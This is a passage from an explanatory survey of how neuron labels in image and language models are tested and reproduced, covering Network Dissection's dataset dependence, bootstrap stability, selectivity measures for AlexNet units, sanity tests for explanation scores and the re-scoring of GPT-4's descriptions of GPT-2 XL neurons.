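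The classifiers worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.087 in the paper's table, though the main text gives 0.078. The highest was 0.267, for "ceiling", and "rock" was slightly negative.

This is weaker evidence of a change in meaning than it seems, because quite different directions can separate the same images when features are correlated. A more direct test would check whether the ADE20k vector for "chair" can be used to detect chairs in Pascal, but the study doesn't report one. It also doesn't compare vectors from two halves of ADE20k, which would show how similar vectors are when the dataset stays the same.

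Differences in image content between the two datasets are a plausible cause of both results. Pascal photographs labelled as bedrooms tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they reset the network's final layer and retrained it on each dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7% of the original predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k is somewhat closer to the scenes the network learned from. When the two datasets give a neuron different labels, this is a reason to prefer the ADE20k label as a description of the neuron's behaviour on such scenes. It doesn't support the claim that the label holds for any natural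 image.

### The list of candidate concepts

Network Dissection can only return a concept on its list. Bau and colleagues warn that a neuron whose concept is missing from Broden will not score well, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeats the warning. With such a lenient cut-off, though, the neuron may instead get the label of a concept that overlaps with the missing one. For example, human annotators described one AlexNet channel as a detector of horizontal lines, but the method labelled it "crosswalk". They described another as a window detector, but the method labelled it "chequered".

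Bau and colleagues asked people whether each label described most of the image patches that activated the neuron most strongly. They compared only neurons for which people had agreed with an earlier human-written description. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the method's poor result in the first layer to the colours and textures in Broden, which matched good descriptions for only a minority of that layer's neurons.

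Adding more concepts may not be enough, because some of those already in Broden are hard for a network to recognise. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on another ResNet-18's features to recognise Broden concepts and the scenes that the concepts are supposed to explain. The median normalised average precision, which corrects for how common each category is, was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. They argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. Leaving out the hard ones would remove some doubtful labels but also shorten the list of concepts.

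*LINE* (2026) labels neurons iteratively, using a language model and a text-to-image model. Both models must have learned the concept in question, and the paper acknowledges that they may not have done so in specialised fields such as medical and satellite imaging. So a method of this kind could still miss a neuron that responds to one hospital's markings on its X-rays.

### Resampling a single dataset

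Even with a fixed source and a fixed list, labels vary with the sample of photographs, which the bootstrap of Yan and colleagues measures. They draw each resample with replacement and at the original size, so some images appear several times and others not at all, and they record how often each concept wins in 100 runs. If "bus" wins 80 times and "train" 20 times, the frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2. (The section on hallucination neurons describes a bootstrap of which neurons a method selects.)

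They applied this to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, which needs no labelled pixels and uses a model that matches images with text. The table shows the average frequency of the most common label and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | Network Dissection: top label | Labels for 90% | CLIP-Dissect: top label | Labels for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
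| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

A single run of Network Dissection on ConvNeXt-Base is a poor basis for any label. On ResNet-50, about one run in five gave something other than the most common label, even though the images came from the same source. Some of the changes between ADE20k and Pascal may therefore be sampling noise, although the rate could be different for the ResNet-18 in that study. Checking for this noise by resampling takes little extra time. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time, because the network has to process each image only once.

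Yan and colleagues also put labels into a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs, and prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. The right label is the candidate that would match the neuron best with unlimited images from the same source. The proof assumes that this candidate is on the list, that it beats every other candidate by some fixed margin, and that the images are independent draws from the source. If the set excludes the right label, at least 95 runs missed it, which is very unlikely when each run has only a small chance of missing.

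This last step treats the runs as independent, which would make 95 misses practically impossible even if each run had a 50% chance of missing. But all 100 runs reuse the same photographs, so most of them can be wrong together if those photographs are unrepresentative. The bound also depends on the margin, which researchers don't know in advance.

The number of images also matters. With 1,197 candidates and a margin of 0.05, their formula for IoU shows that keeping the chance of a miss in one run below 5% requires about 8,600 independent examples in which the neuron fires or the concept appears. Broden averages 491 images per object class. Like their bound for recall, this is a worst-case bound, so the frequencies are more useful in practice than the guarantee.

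Yan and colleagues present the bootstrap as a test of consistency across probing datasets but, as in the Quora example, it can't show the effect of moving to a new source. ADE20k has about 99 images with dogs, and 95% of resamples will have between roughly 79 and 118. If dog images were as common as in Pascal, where they make up 12%, ADE20k would have nearly 2,400, a count that no realistic number of resamples will produce.

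A neuron could therefore get the label "chair" in all 100 resamples of ADE20k and "horse" in all 100 resamples of Pascal. Its label would be perfectly stable within each dataset, but a claim that it detects chairs in any natural image would still be wrong. To separate the effect of the dataset from sampling noise, one would have to bootstrap both datasets with a shared list of names and check whether the labels differ more between the datasets than within them. Wilam made this kind of comparison in a study of Python code, but neither Ramaswamy and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues report one for image neurons.

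## AlexNet "object detectors" under different selectivity measures

Changing the selectivity measure can cast doubt on a neuron's label, even when the network and photographs stay the same. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same AlexNet units. Some units looked almost perfectly selective on one measure and poorly selective on another.

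The study was a response to a popular way of finding "object detectors". In 2015, Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly and asked people what the important parts of those images showed. If more than 75% of the images fitted one description, such as "lamp", they called the unit a detector. Gale and colleagues asked whether such units would distinguish images of the object from other images.

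They ran about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then examined 233 channels in the last convolutional layer (conv5) and 4,977 units in the two layers after it (fc6 and fc7). These were their main measures:

- Localist selectivity: a unit has it if every image of a class activates the unit more than any other image does.
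- Precision: the share of the unit's top 60 images that belong to the most common class among them.
- Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS): (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class and μ₂ its average on all other images.
- Human reading of synthesized images: a second network generates images that strongly activate the unit, and people say whether they show a common object.
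- Recall at perfect precision: the share of the class's images that activate the unit more than every image from outside the class.
- Maximum informedness: recall plus specificity minus 1, at the threshold and for the class that make this highest. Specificity is the share of images outside the class that stay below the threshold.

No unit had localist selectivity, but in fc7, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487 units, about two-thirds of those examined, had a CCMAS above 0.9. Unit fc7.255 had a precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.9 for Monarch butterflies. Its recall at perfect precision was 0.08, the highest found, which means that at least one non-Monarch image activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

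### How a precise unit can miss most of its class

Suppose 90 of a unit's top 100 images show one class, and the dataset has 1,300 images of this class. Precision is 0.9, but recall is about 0.07 (90 of 1,300). Precision would be the same even if the other 1,210 images activated the unit weakly or not at all.

Of the 60 images that most activate unit fc6.1199, 59 show Monarchs, which makes it a Monarch detector by the 2015 standard. But those 59 are only 5% of the dataset's 1,241 Monarch images, 72 of which don't activate the unit at all.

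A lower threshold includes more Monarchs but also more of the other images, which outnumber them by almost 600 to one. At the threshold that maximises informedness, the unit scores 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above that threshold are not Monarchs. Specificity can stay high despite this because it is a share of the roughly 720,000 non-Monarch images. If 5% of those exceed the threshold, specificity is 0.95, but about 36,000 non-Monarch images are included with at most 1,241 Monarchs.

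The figure of 99% can't be exactly right for every unit, because they also give it for the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91. Recall can't exceed 1, so that score allows at most 9% of the other images, or about 65,000, above the threshold. Reaching that limit would require all 1,241 Monarchs to be above it too, so at most 98% of the images above the threshold are wrong. The unit would still be a poor detector at that threshold if 98% of those images were wrong.

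CCMAS has a different weakness because it compares averages. If only one image in the dataset activates a unit, the unit's CCMAS for that image's class is 1. Unit fc7.31 had the highest CCMAS of any hidden unit, 0.94, but its precision was 0.11. A unit can also have a high CCMAS for more than one class. Unit fc7.0 scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but its precision was highest for "orangutan", at 0.14.

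The results differed again when people judged synthesized images. Five or six people looked at each panel of 100 images and said whether it showed a common object. At least 80% of them said yes for 59% of the units in the output layer, but for only 4% of channels in conv5 and 3% of units in fc6. The object they named matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most in only 34% of cases in conv5 and 23% in fc6, and the conv5 figure is based on only about 11 channels. For one of these channels, people saw dogs and the top photograph was a retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

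### Bus detectors in other networks

Gale and colleagues tested units in two newer image classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, to see whether they do better. Earlier researchers had used Network Dissection to label 49 units as bus detectors because each had an IoU of at least 0.04 with buses. Seven were in a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes, 17 were in a GoogLeNet trained to classify scenes, and 25 were in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The test set had 100 images from each ImageNet class, including 300 images of buses.

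Almost every bus activated these units to some extent, but so did many other images. No unit had more than 58 buses among its top 100 images, and nine had none. One of these nine had the highest IoU for buses of any unit in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Its average activation was 72.5 on buses and 22.8 on other images, but the images that activated it most showed other things.

This is good evidence that a label from Network Dissection doesn't make a unit useful for sorting ImageNet photographs, but weaker evidence that the label was wrong. ImageNet gives each photograph one class, so a street scene labeled "traffic light" counts against a bus detector even if there is a bus in it. Network Dissection measures where in the image the unit responds, and would count that bus in the unit's favor. Two of the three networks were also trained on scenes, which differ from ImageNet's pictures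 of single objects.

### The case for keeping the word "detector"

Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a detector must be is partly a question of terminology, but they argue that the AlexNet units aren't selective enough to be called detectors. They mention a moderate standard under which, at some threshold, a unit should fire on more than half of the class, and more than half of the images it fires on should belong to the class. Unit fc6.1199 misses this standard at both thresholds described above, because its top 60 images include too few of the Monarchs, and at the threshold for maximum informedness it fires on too many other images. Gale and colleagues don't report recall at a precision of 50%, which would show whether any threshold in between meets the standard.

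Unit fc6.1199 could still be called a Monarch detector on the grounds that Monarchs make up 0.17% of the images but 98% of the unit's top 60. That is about 570 times their share of the dataset, which can't be an accident. Similarly, if 58 of a bus unit's top 100 images are buses, that is more than 190 times what chance would produce.

A 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues, which Gale and colleagues cite, also provides some causal evidence. When Zhou and colleagues removed the most selective units from a network, its accuracy tended to fall more on the matching categories than on others. Morcos and colleagues reported the same year that highly selective units weren't especially important to a network's performance, but they measured selectivity with CCMAS, so their result may not apply to units with high precision.

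A network can also recognise Monarchs without a single unit that responds to all of them, by combining many units that each respond to some feature of Monarchs, such as a wing pattern. Gale and colleagues think that fc6.1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs, which seems the most plausible interpretation. "Monarch detector" suggests to most readers that the unit fires on most Monarchs and not on other images. The unit does carry information about Monarchs, but no threshold includes most of them while excluding other images.

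### Testing the measures

When two measures disagree about fc6.1199, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is misleading, because nobody knows what the unit represents. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid this problem with their two tests, which check whether a score falls when a good label is damaged. To run the tests on 18 measures, they put the measures in a common form, which they call NeuronEval.

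In NeuronEval, every evaluation compares two lists of numbers. For 100 photographs, one list has the neuron's 100 activations. The other has 100 values between 0 and 1 that record whether each photograph shows the concept. The explanation score is some function of the two lists. They fit 19 earlier studies into this form, and the studies then differ in only four respects:

- the formula that compares the lists;
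- the source of the concept values, such as human raters, an existing labelled dataset or another model;
- whether each entry stands for an image, a pixel or a token;
- the probing dataset.

Network Dissection, for example, computes IoU over the pixels of labelled images. In a common method for text neurons, a language model predicts the activations from the label, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. When raters judge only the top-activating images, the score is the share of those images that show the concept. This is precision as defined here, though Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall. Its weakness is that it does not depend on whether any of the other images show the concept.

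The Missing Labels Test deletes half of the positive values to imitate a label that is too narrow, like "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats. The Extra Labels Test adds the same number of false ones to imitate a label that is too broad, like "animal" for a neuron that fires only on dogs. In both tests, the score should fall by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 images show a lighthouse, and a neuron has an activation of 1 on exactly those images and 0 on the rest. The Missing Labels Test leaves about 50 images with the lighthouse label. IoU then falls from 1 to 50/100, or 0.5, and correlation falls from 1 to 0.71. The mean activation difference, which is the average activation on labelled images minus the average on the others, fails the test because it only drops from 1 to 0.9995. The labelled images still average 1, and the 50 lighthouse images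 that lost their label raise the average of the 99,950 unlabelled images to only 0.0005.

In the Extra Labels Test, 100 random images without a lighthouse also get the label. IoU again falls to 0.5 (100/200) and correlation to 0.71. Precision stays at 1 because all 100 images that activate the neuron still have the label. A researcher who looks only at those images therefore can't see the false labels.

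Top-and-random sampling, which mixes some of the highest-activating inputs with random ones to save money, fails on the same example. With 25 top images and 25 random ones, fewer than one sample in twenty would contain any of the 100 false labels, so the correlation would usually stay at 1.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on neurons in eight settings with image and language models. They treat a measure as reliable if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in each test, both in these experiments and in simulations of ideal neurons. The table gives the experimental results for some measures.

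| Measure | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (their "recall") | 99% | 0% | no |
| Recall (their "precision") | 46% | 100% | no |
| AUC, using the label to predict firing | 95% | 59% | no |
| AUROC, using activation to predict the concept | 53% | 100% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | no |
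| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall | 94% | 100% | yes |
| AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |

Rare concepts cause most of the failures. In the simulations, when the neuron fired on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except precision passed the Extra Labels Test. With rarer concepts, the damaged labels are far outnumbered by images that neither show the concept nor activate the neuron.

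This also applies to some of the measures in the AlexNet study. Informedness adds recall to specificity, and removing half of a rare class's labels at random barely changes either. A unit can therefore score 0.91 even when nearly all the images above its threshold belong to other classes. CCMAS compares averages, so it has much the same problem as the mean activation difference.

A measure like AUROC can also be too easy to satisfy. In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) studied ten highly selective neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. His selectivity score, which equals AUROC under standard assumptions, was close to 1 for all ten, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002. When he averaged it with scores for causal effect, robustness to altered images and recognition by people, the standard deviation rose to 0.07. High selectivity scores were expected because he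 had picked the neurons for their selectivity, but scores this similar don't help to rank the neurons.

Oikarinen and colleagues present the two tests as a minimum requirement, and cosine similarity passes both even though it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. They also checked how consistently each measure ranked the right label above the wrong ones for neurons whose concept is known, such as those in a classifier's output layer. A perfect measure would score 1. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and IoU and F1 (both 0.81). Precision scored 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. These results are a good reason to prefer correlation, but they give little reason to prefer IoU to recall, which scored 0.80 despite having failed the Missing Labels Test.

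### Asking people about more than the top images

Computing a correlation requires a concept value for every image, which is expensive to collect from people. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that having raters check one label against 50,000 images would cost about $600. They reduced this to $2.16 by showing raters fewer images and handling raters' mistakes better.

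A small random sample would usually contain no images of a rare concept, so they used SigLIP, another model that matches images with text, to estimate which images show the concept. They then sampled images more often if the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate were both far from average. They corrected for the resulting bias by reweighting, so an image that was 50 times as likely to be picked as in a random sample counts a fiftieth as much.

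Raters' mistakes matter because a rare concept is absent from most images, and each of those images can produce a false positive. In a validation study with ten neurons, 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image, raters on Amazon's crowd-work platform were wrong about 23% of the time. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, a rater with that error rate would wrongly mark about 230 of the other 999. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), put the error rate at 13%, based on only five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". The rate evidently depends a lot on which concepts people are asked about.

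To allow for mistakes, the researchers used Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. Suppose that a concept appears in 5% of images and two of three raters say they see it in a particular one. A majority vote would count the concept as present. With an error rate of 23%, the probability that it is really there is:

(0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23) / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) ≈ 0.15

Even if all three raters say yes, the probability is only about 0.66. The starting probability can be 5% for every image, or SigLIP can supply a separate one for each.

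The main study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B/16, giving 1,000 neuron-label pairs. Three raters judged each of 180 images per pair, at a total cost of $2,160. Linear Explanations, which is designed to fit the whole range of activations, did best. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use large language models to describe the top images, did no better than simpler methods, partly because their labels were often too specific.

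Even the best method had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Squaring this suggests that a typical label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations. The labels may still be correct, because many neurons respond to several things. One ResNet-50 neuron, for example, fires on both trains and invertebrates. If a neuron fired equally often on four unrelated rare concepts, a perfect label for one of them would have a correlation of about 0.5. Some neurons in ViT-B/16 had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to fire only on mountain goats and ibexes.

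The headline ranking may be biased towards Linear Explanations. The winning version of that method used SigLIP to produce its labels, and the headline results also used SigLIP to interpret the ratings, which could favour labels that match SigLIP's predictions. Giving every image the same starting probability removes SigLIP from the interpretation of the ratings. With this change, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but its average on ViT-B/16 fell from 0.25 to 0.10, and its lead there over the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.43).

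### What a re-test has to keep the same

The ratings behind the 0.25 and the 0.10 are identical, as are the neurons, the labels and the images. A researcher who compared one of these figures with a score from another study could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between neurons. The bus units show how many such differences a single comparison can contain:

| | Network Dissection | Gale and colleagues |
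|---|---|---|
| Images | Broden | 100 from each ImageNet class |
| What counts as a bus | pixels marked as a bus | an image in one of three bus classes |
| Which activations count | the highest 0.5%, over all positions | the 100 highest-scoring images |
| Score | IoU | precision |

With four changes at once, nobody can say which of them made the label look worse. Before treating a lower score as evidence against a label, a re-test should keep the following the same, apart from the one thing it sets out to change:

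- the neuron, and the way a channel's grid of activations becomes one number;
- the images, including any filtering (the AlexNet study left out every image that the network got wrong) and how common the concept is among them;
- the wording of the concept, and who or what decides whether an image shows it;
- the threshold or sampling rule;
- the formula, and which of the two lists it treats as the prediction.

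If the dataset has to change, the concept should be about equally common in both versions, or the researcher should reweight the data to make it so. Otherwise precision and IoU can fall just because the concept has become rarer.

Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that a score based on a written explanation depends on the models that write and judge the explanation, as well as on how interpretable the unit is. They studied sparse autoencoder features, but the point applies equally to neurons. A re-test of an existing automated label should therefore keep its exact words. If a newer model writes a new label for the same neuron and the score goes up, that doesn't confirm the old label.

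Sampling error also limits how closely two scores can be expected to agree. The validation study for *Beyond Top Activations* used 180 images and three raters, and its estimates were off by about 20% on average, even with SigLIP. Two careful studies could therefore report correlations of 0.20 and 0.24 for the same neuron and label from sampling error alone.

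## GPT-2 XL neuron explanations and the comparison of score distributions

Checking one label for each of the 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL would cost about $660,000 at $2.16 a label, the price that Oikarinen and colleagues reached with human raters. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4, a newer and larger OpenAI model, to write a description of every one of these neurons and to test the descriptions.

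Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure, which is known as simulation scoring:

1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens from GPT-2's training data through the model, and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with a number beside each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron does.
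3. Give the description to a simulator, here GPT-4 again, along with ten other excerpts but no activations. For each token, the simulator predicts how strongly the neuron fires, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations over all 640 tokens. This is the explanation score.

Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 5 and 5. The correlation is 0.58. A prediction of 0, 0, 0 and 5 would score 1, because correlation depends on the pattern, not the scale.

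Five of the ten excerpts in step 3 strongly activate the neuron and the other five are random, so this is a top-and-random score. A random-only score, which would use ten random excerpts, can be very different for a neuron that represents a rare concept. If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions a volcano, ten random excerpts include a volcano only about 1% of the time. The rest of the time, even a perfect description of a volcano neuron is scored only on whatever weak activity the neuron shows on other text. This makes a high random-only score rarer and more impressive. The notes to OpenAI's code, which Ecosyste.ms has copied, link to a list of neurons that "score high on random, possibly monosemantic?" The published data include both kinds of excerpt, so anyone can calculate both scores, but the two kinds of score are not comparable with each other.

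### The published scores

OpenAI's announcement, which has the same title as the paper, says that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly. It reports that over 1,000 neurons have an explanation that scored at least 0.8, but it doesn't give an average score.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) sampled 400 of the 307,200 neurons and recalculated their top-and-random scores from GPT-4's stored predictions. The mean was 0.160, with a standard error of 0.010, and the median was 0.099, so the average over all the neurons is probably between 0.14 and 0.18.

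The number of high-scoring neurons is less clear. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons scoring 0.8 or above, which is 0.55% of the total. That is consistent with "over 1,000", but 1,000 neurons would be only 0.33%, and the difference matters for anyone who wants to reproduce the share.

### Comparing new scores with old ones

Chen rescored 400 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, keeping the neurons, descriptions and excerpts the same and replacing only the simulator. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the average score was 0.125, which looks like a failure to reproduce the published 0.160. With Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, the average was 0.197. With two small open models of the same type as Jev, it was 0.012 and 0.000. A comparison of scores therefore can't isolate the quality of the descriptions unless it uses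 the same simulator.

The results also depend on the scoring rule. When Chen used rank correlation, which uses only the order of the activations, Jev's lead disappeared, and GPT-4 scored 0.083 and Jev scored 0.074. The text sample matters as well. On sparse autoencoder features from the smallest GPT-2, Jev averaged 0.478 on short snippets from a public database and 0.331 on longer windows of ordinary web text, though the two sets also differed in their mix of active and inactive examples.

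A fair comparison should also draw its neurons from the same layers. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in GPT-2 XL's early layers, so a sample weighted towards those layers would score higher than the model as a whole. Papers on newer labelling methods still report progress as a higher correlation, as *NeuronScope* (2026) does for three open models. Such a gain is only meaningful if all of these conditions were the same for the old method.

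The mean alone is a poor summary of the scores. Jev's mean was 0.037 above GPT-4's, but its median was 0.070 above, so GPT-4's mean evidently depends more on a minority of high-scoring neurons. It is better to compare several quantiles, such as the 10th, 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, along with the share of neurons above a fixed score.

The mean is even less informative about the highest-scoring neurons. If all the neurons above 0.8, about three in every thousand, dropped to 0.15, the mean would fall by only about 0.002, a fifth of the standard error in Chen's sample.

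If both studies scored the same neurons, it is best to compare the scores neuron by neuron. Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons and lower on 144. Pairing the scores gave the average difference a standard error of 0.006, compared with about 0.013 if the two sets of scores had come from separate samples of 400 neurons.

Pairing also reveals changes that cancel out across neurons. If one neuron falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and another rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the two distributions are identical, but neither neuron's original score has been reproduced. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Chen's data, where a standard error of 0.006 for 400 pairs implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.12, three times the change in the average.

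### How many neurons it takes to check the tail

If 0.33% of neurons score at least 0.8, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 3.3 of them. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.0033)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4%, so a researcher who finds none has only weak evidence that the published share is too high for her set-up. If the true share is 0.55%, as the count by Huang and colleagues implies, the expected number rises to 5.5 and the chance of finding none falls to 0.4%.

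Measuring the share takes a much larger sample. For a share p and a sample of n neurons, the 95% margin of error, as a fraction of p, is about

1.96 × √((1 − p) / (np)).

Estimating the share of high scorers with a margin of error of 30% of its value requires about 43 high scorers in the sample. If the share is 0.33%, that takes about 13,000 neurons, and the estimate could still be anywhere from 0.23% to 0.43%. If the share is 0.55%, about 7,700 neurons would be enough.

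Since OpenAI has published a score for every neuron, one could save compute by re-scoring only a few hundred neurons from above 0.8 and a few hundred from each lower band, then weighting the results by the number of neurons in each band. The lower bands are essential because re-testing only the top neurons would almost certainly make the original scores look inflated.

### Why selected neurons score lower the second time

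A neuron's score depends partly on luck, such as which five random excerpts the simulator gets. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have a long-run average score of 0.75, another 100 each have 0.85, and any single score is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. In the first test, 550 neurons score at least 0.8, and their average is 0.86. In a second test, the same 550 average 0.76, and only 275 of them reach 0.8 again.

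These neurons haven't changed, but their scores fell because the researcher picked them partly for first scores that were high by luck. Meanwhile, 275 of the neurons that missed 0.8 the first time now reach it, so the total is again 550 and the distribution looks perfectly reproduced. Scores can therefore drop among selected neurons while the overall distribution stays the same, and such a drop isn't by itself evidence against the neurons' labels.

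Lee and colleagues drew ten neurons with published scores above 0.35 from each layer, had GPT-4 write new descriptions with the original prompt, and scored these. The new scores averaged 0.228, well below the 0.35 that every neuron had previously exceeded. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 0.121.

Some of this drop comes from the new descriptions and the change of simulator to GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, rather than from selection. The random neurons give a rough idea of how much these changes lowered scores, since their score of 0.121 is about three-quarters of the 0.160 in Chen's sample. If the selected neurons had lost the same proportion, they would still have averaged more than 0.26. The rest of the drop is about what one would expect if luck had played a part in their selection, although some could come from OpenAI's extra steps to refine its published descriptions.

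Lee and colleagues mention selection bias for a different reason, when comparing OpenAI's prompt with four simpler ones. OpenAI's prompt scored highest on the selected neurons (0.228, against 0.217 to 0.225 for the others) but ranked fourth of five on the random ones. They point out that the first comparison is unfair because the neurons were chosen for scoring well with OpenAI's prompt. The sample therefore excludes neurons that OpenAI's prompt describes badly, even if a new prompt describes them well. The differences between prompts were too small to be significant.

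People can also find the descriptions good despite the low scores. Five of the researchers rated descriptions of neurons from the same above-0.35 group without knowing which prompt had produced them, and those from GPT-4 and the original prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5. However, the raters judged each description against a display of the neuron's activations, and a description can fit such a display well without predicting activations on new text.

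### Three hundred high scorers on new sentences

Huang and colleagues re-tested 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8. Their observational mode is the "all and only" check described earlier. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fits the description. They checked the results by hand and removed invalid or ambiguous sentences.

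The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions (recall 0.64), and 50% of the words they fired on fit (precision 0.50). The average F1, which combines the two, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the descriptions do contain information about their neurons. However, a reader who takes a description such as "days of the week" literally will be wrong about half the time when the neuron fires.

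That neuron also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on", and the weekdays it misses don't follow "on". Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, responds about as strongly to words for big or major ones. Huang and colleagues examined 100 descriptions whose neurons also fired on text the descriptions didn't cover. In at least six cases, that text included opposites of what was described. Most of the others involved concepts with no apparent link to the description.

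A description with such errors can score 0.8 because the excerpts used for scoring rarely include text that would expose them. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a description that reads "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random excerpts will include it about 0.5% of the time, so the description would usually get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. The same weakness made top-and-random sampling fail the sanity tests for measures.

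OpenAI could reply that it never claimed what Huang and colleagues tested. According to its announcement, a score of 0.8 means that the explanation accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour, and even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Sentences written by GPT-3.5 are arguably unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues also counted every activation above zero as firing, which is strict because OpenAI's correlation-based score gives little weight to weak activations.

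The reply works better for precision than for recall. With a higher threshold, the neurons might fire on fewer irrelevant words, which might improve precision. But zero is already the most generous threshold for recall, and the neurons still failed to fire on 36% of the words that fit their descriptions. Some of these failures may be due to vague wording. For example, "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, and over 30% of all descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Descriptions of spelling or other aspects of form are easier to check, and their recall was higher, at 0.78 against 0.62 for the rest.

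Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and GPT-4's score. Every neuron in the sample had a score between 0.8 and 1, and even a useful score may show almost no correlation in such a narrow range. Testing whether the score separates good descriptions from bad ones would require neurons from the whole range of scores.

They then trained a simple classifier on the activations of several neurons to recognise text that fits a description. They used either the neurons with the most similar descriptions or random neurons from one layer.

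| F1 for | One neuron, no classifier | One | Two | Four | Sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with matching descriptions | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Random neurons | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

With sixteen neurons, the descriptions hardly help in choosing them. Huang and colleagues suggest that a sample of that size already includes most of the relevant neurons. Or the classifier may be able to learn the concept from almost any sixteen neurons, as happened with parts of speech in BERT. Either way, the result counts against the claim that a concept is localized in the neurons whose descriptions mention it.

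### Swapping activations between sentences

The intervention mode uses the swap described earlier, which replaces a neuron's activation for one year with its activation for another. Huang and colleagues chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 27% of the descriptions. For each concept, they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital.

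Because they expected the concepts to be spread over many neurons, they swapped groups of neurons instead of single ones. They ranked a layer's neurons in three ways: by how well GPT-4's explanation tied them to the concept, by how closely their activations followed the concept's words in the test sentences, and at random. They swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to the whole layer, and counted how often the output changed as it should across 256 sentence pairs.

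The ranking by activations worked far better than the other two. GPT-4's ranking did about as well as the random one on every task except numbers. Using the descriptions to choose neurons would therefore barely help someone edit what GPT-2 XL does with locations.

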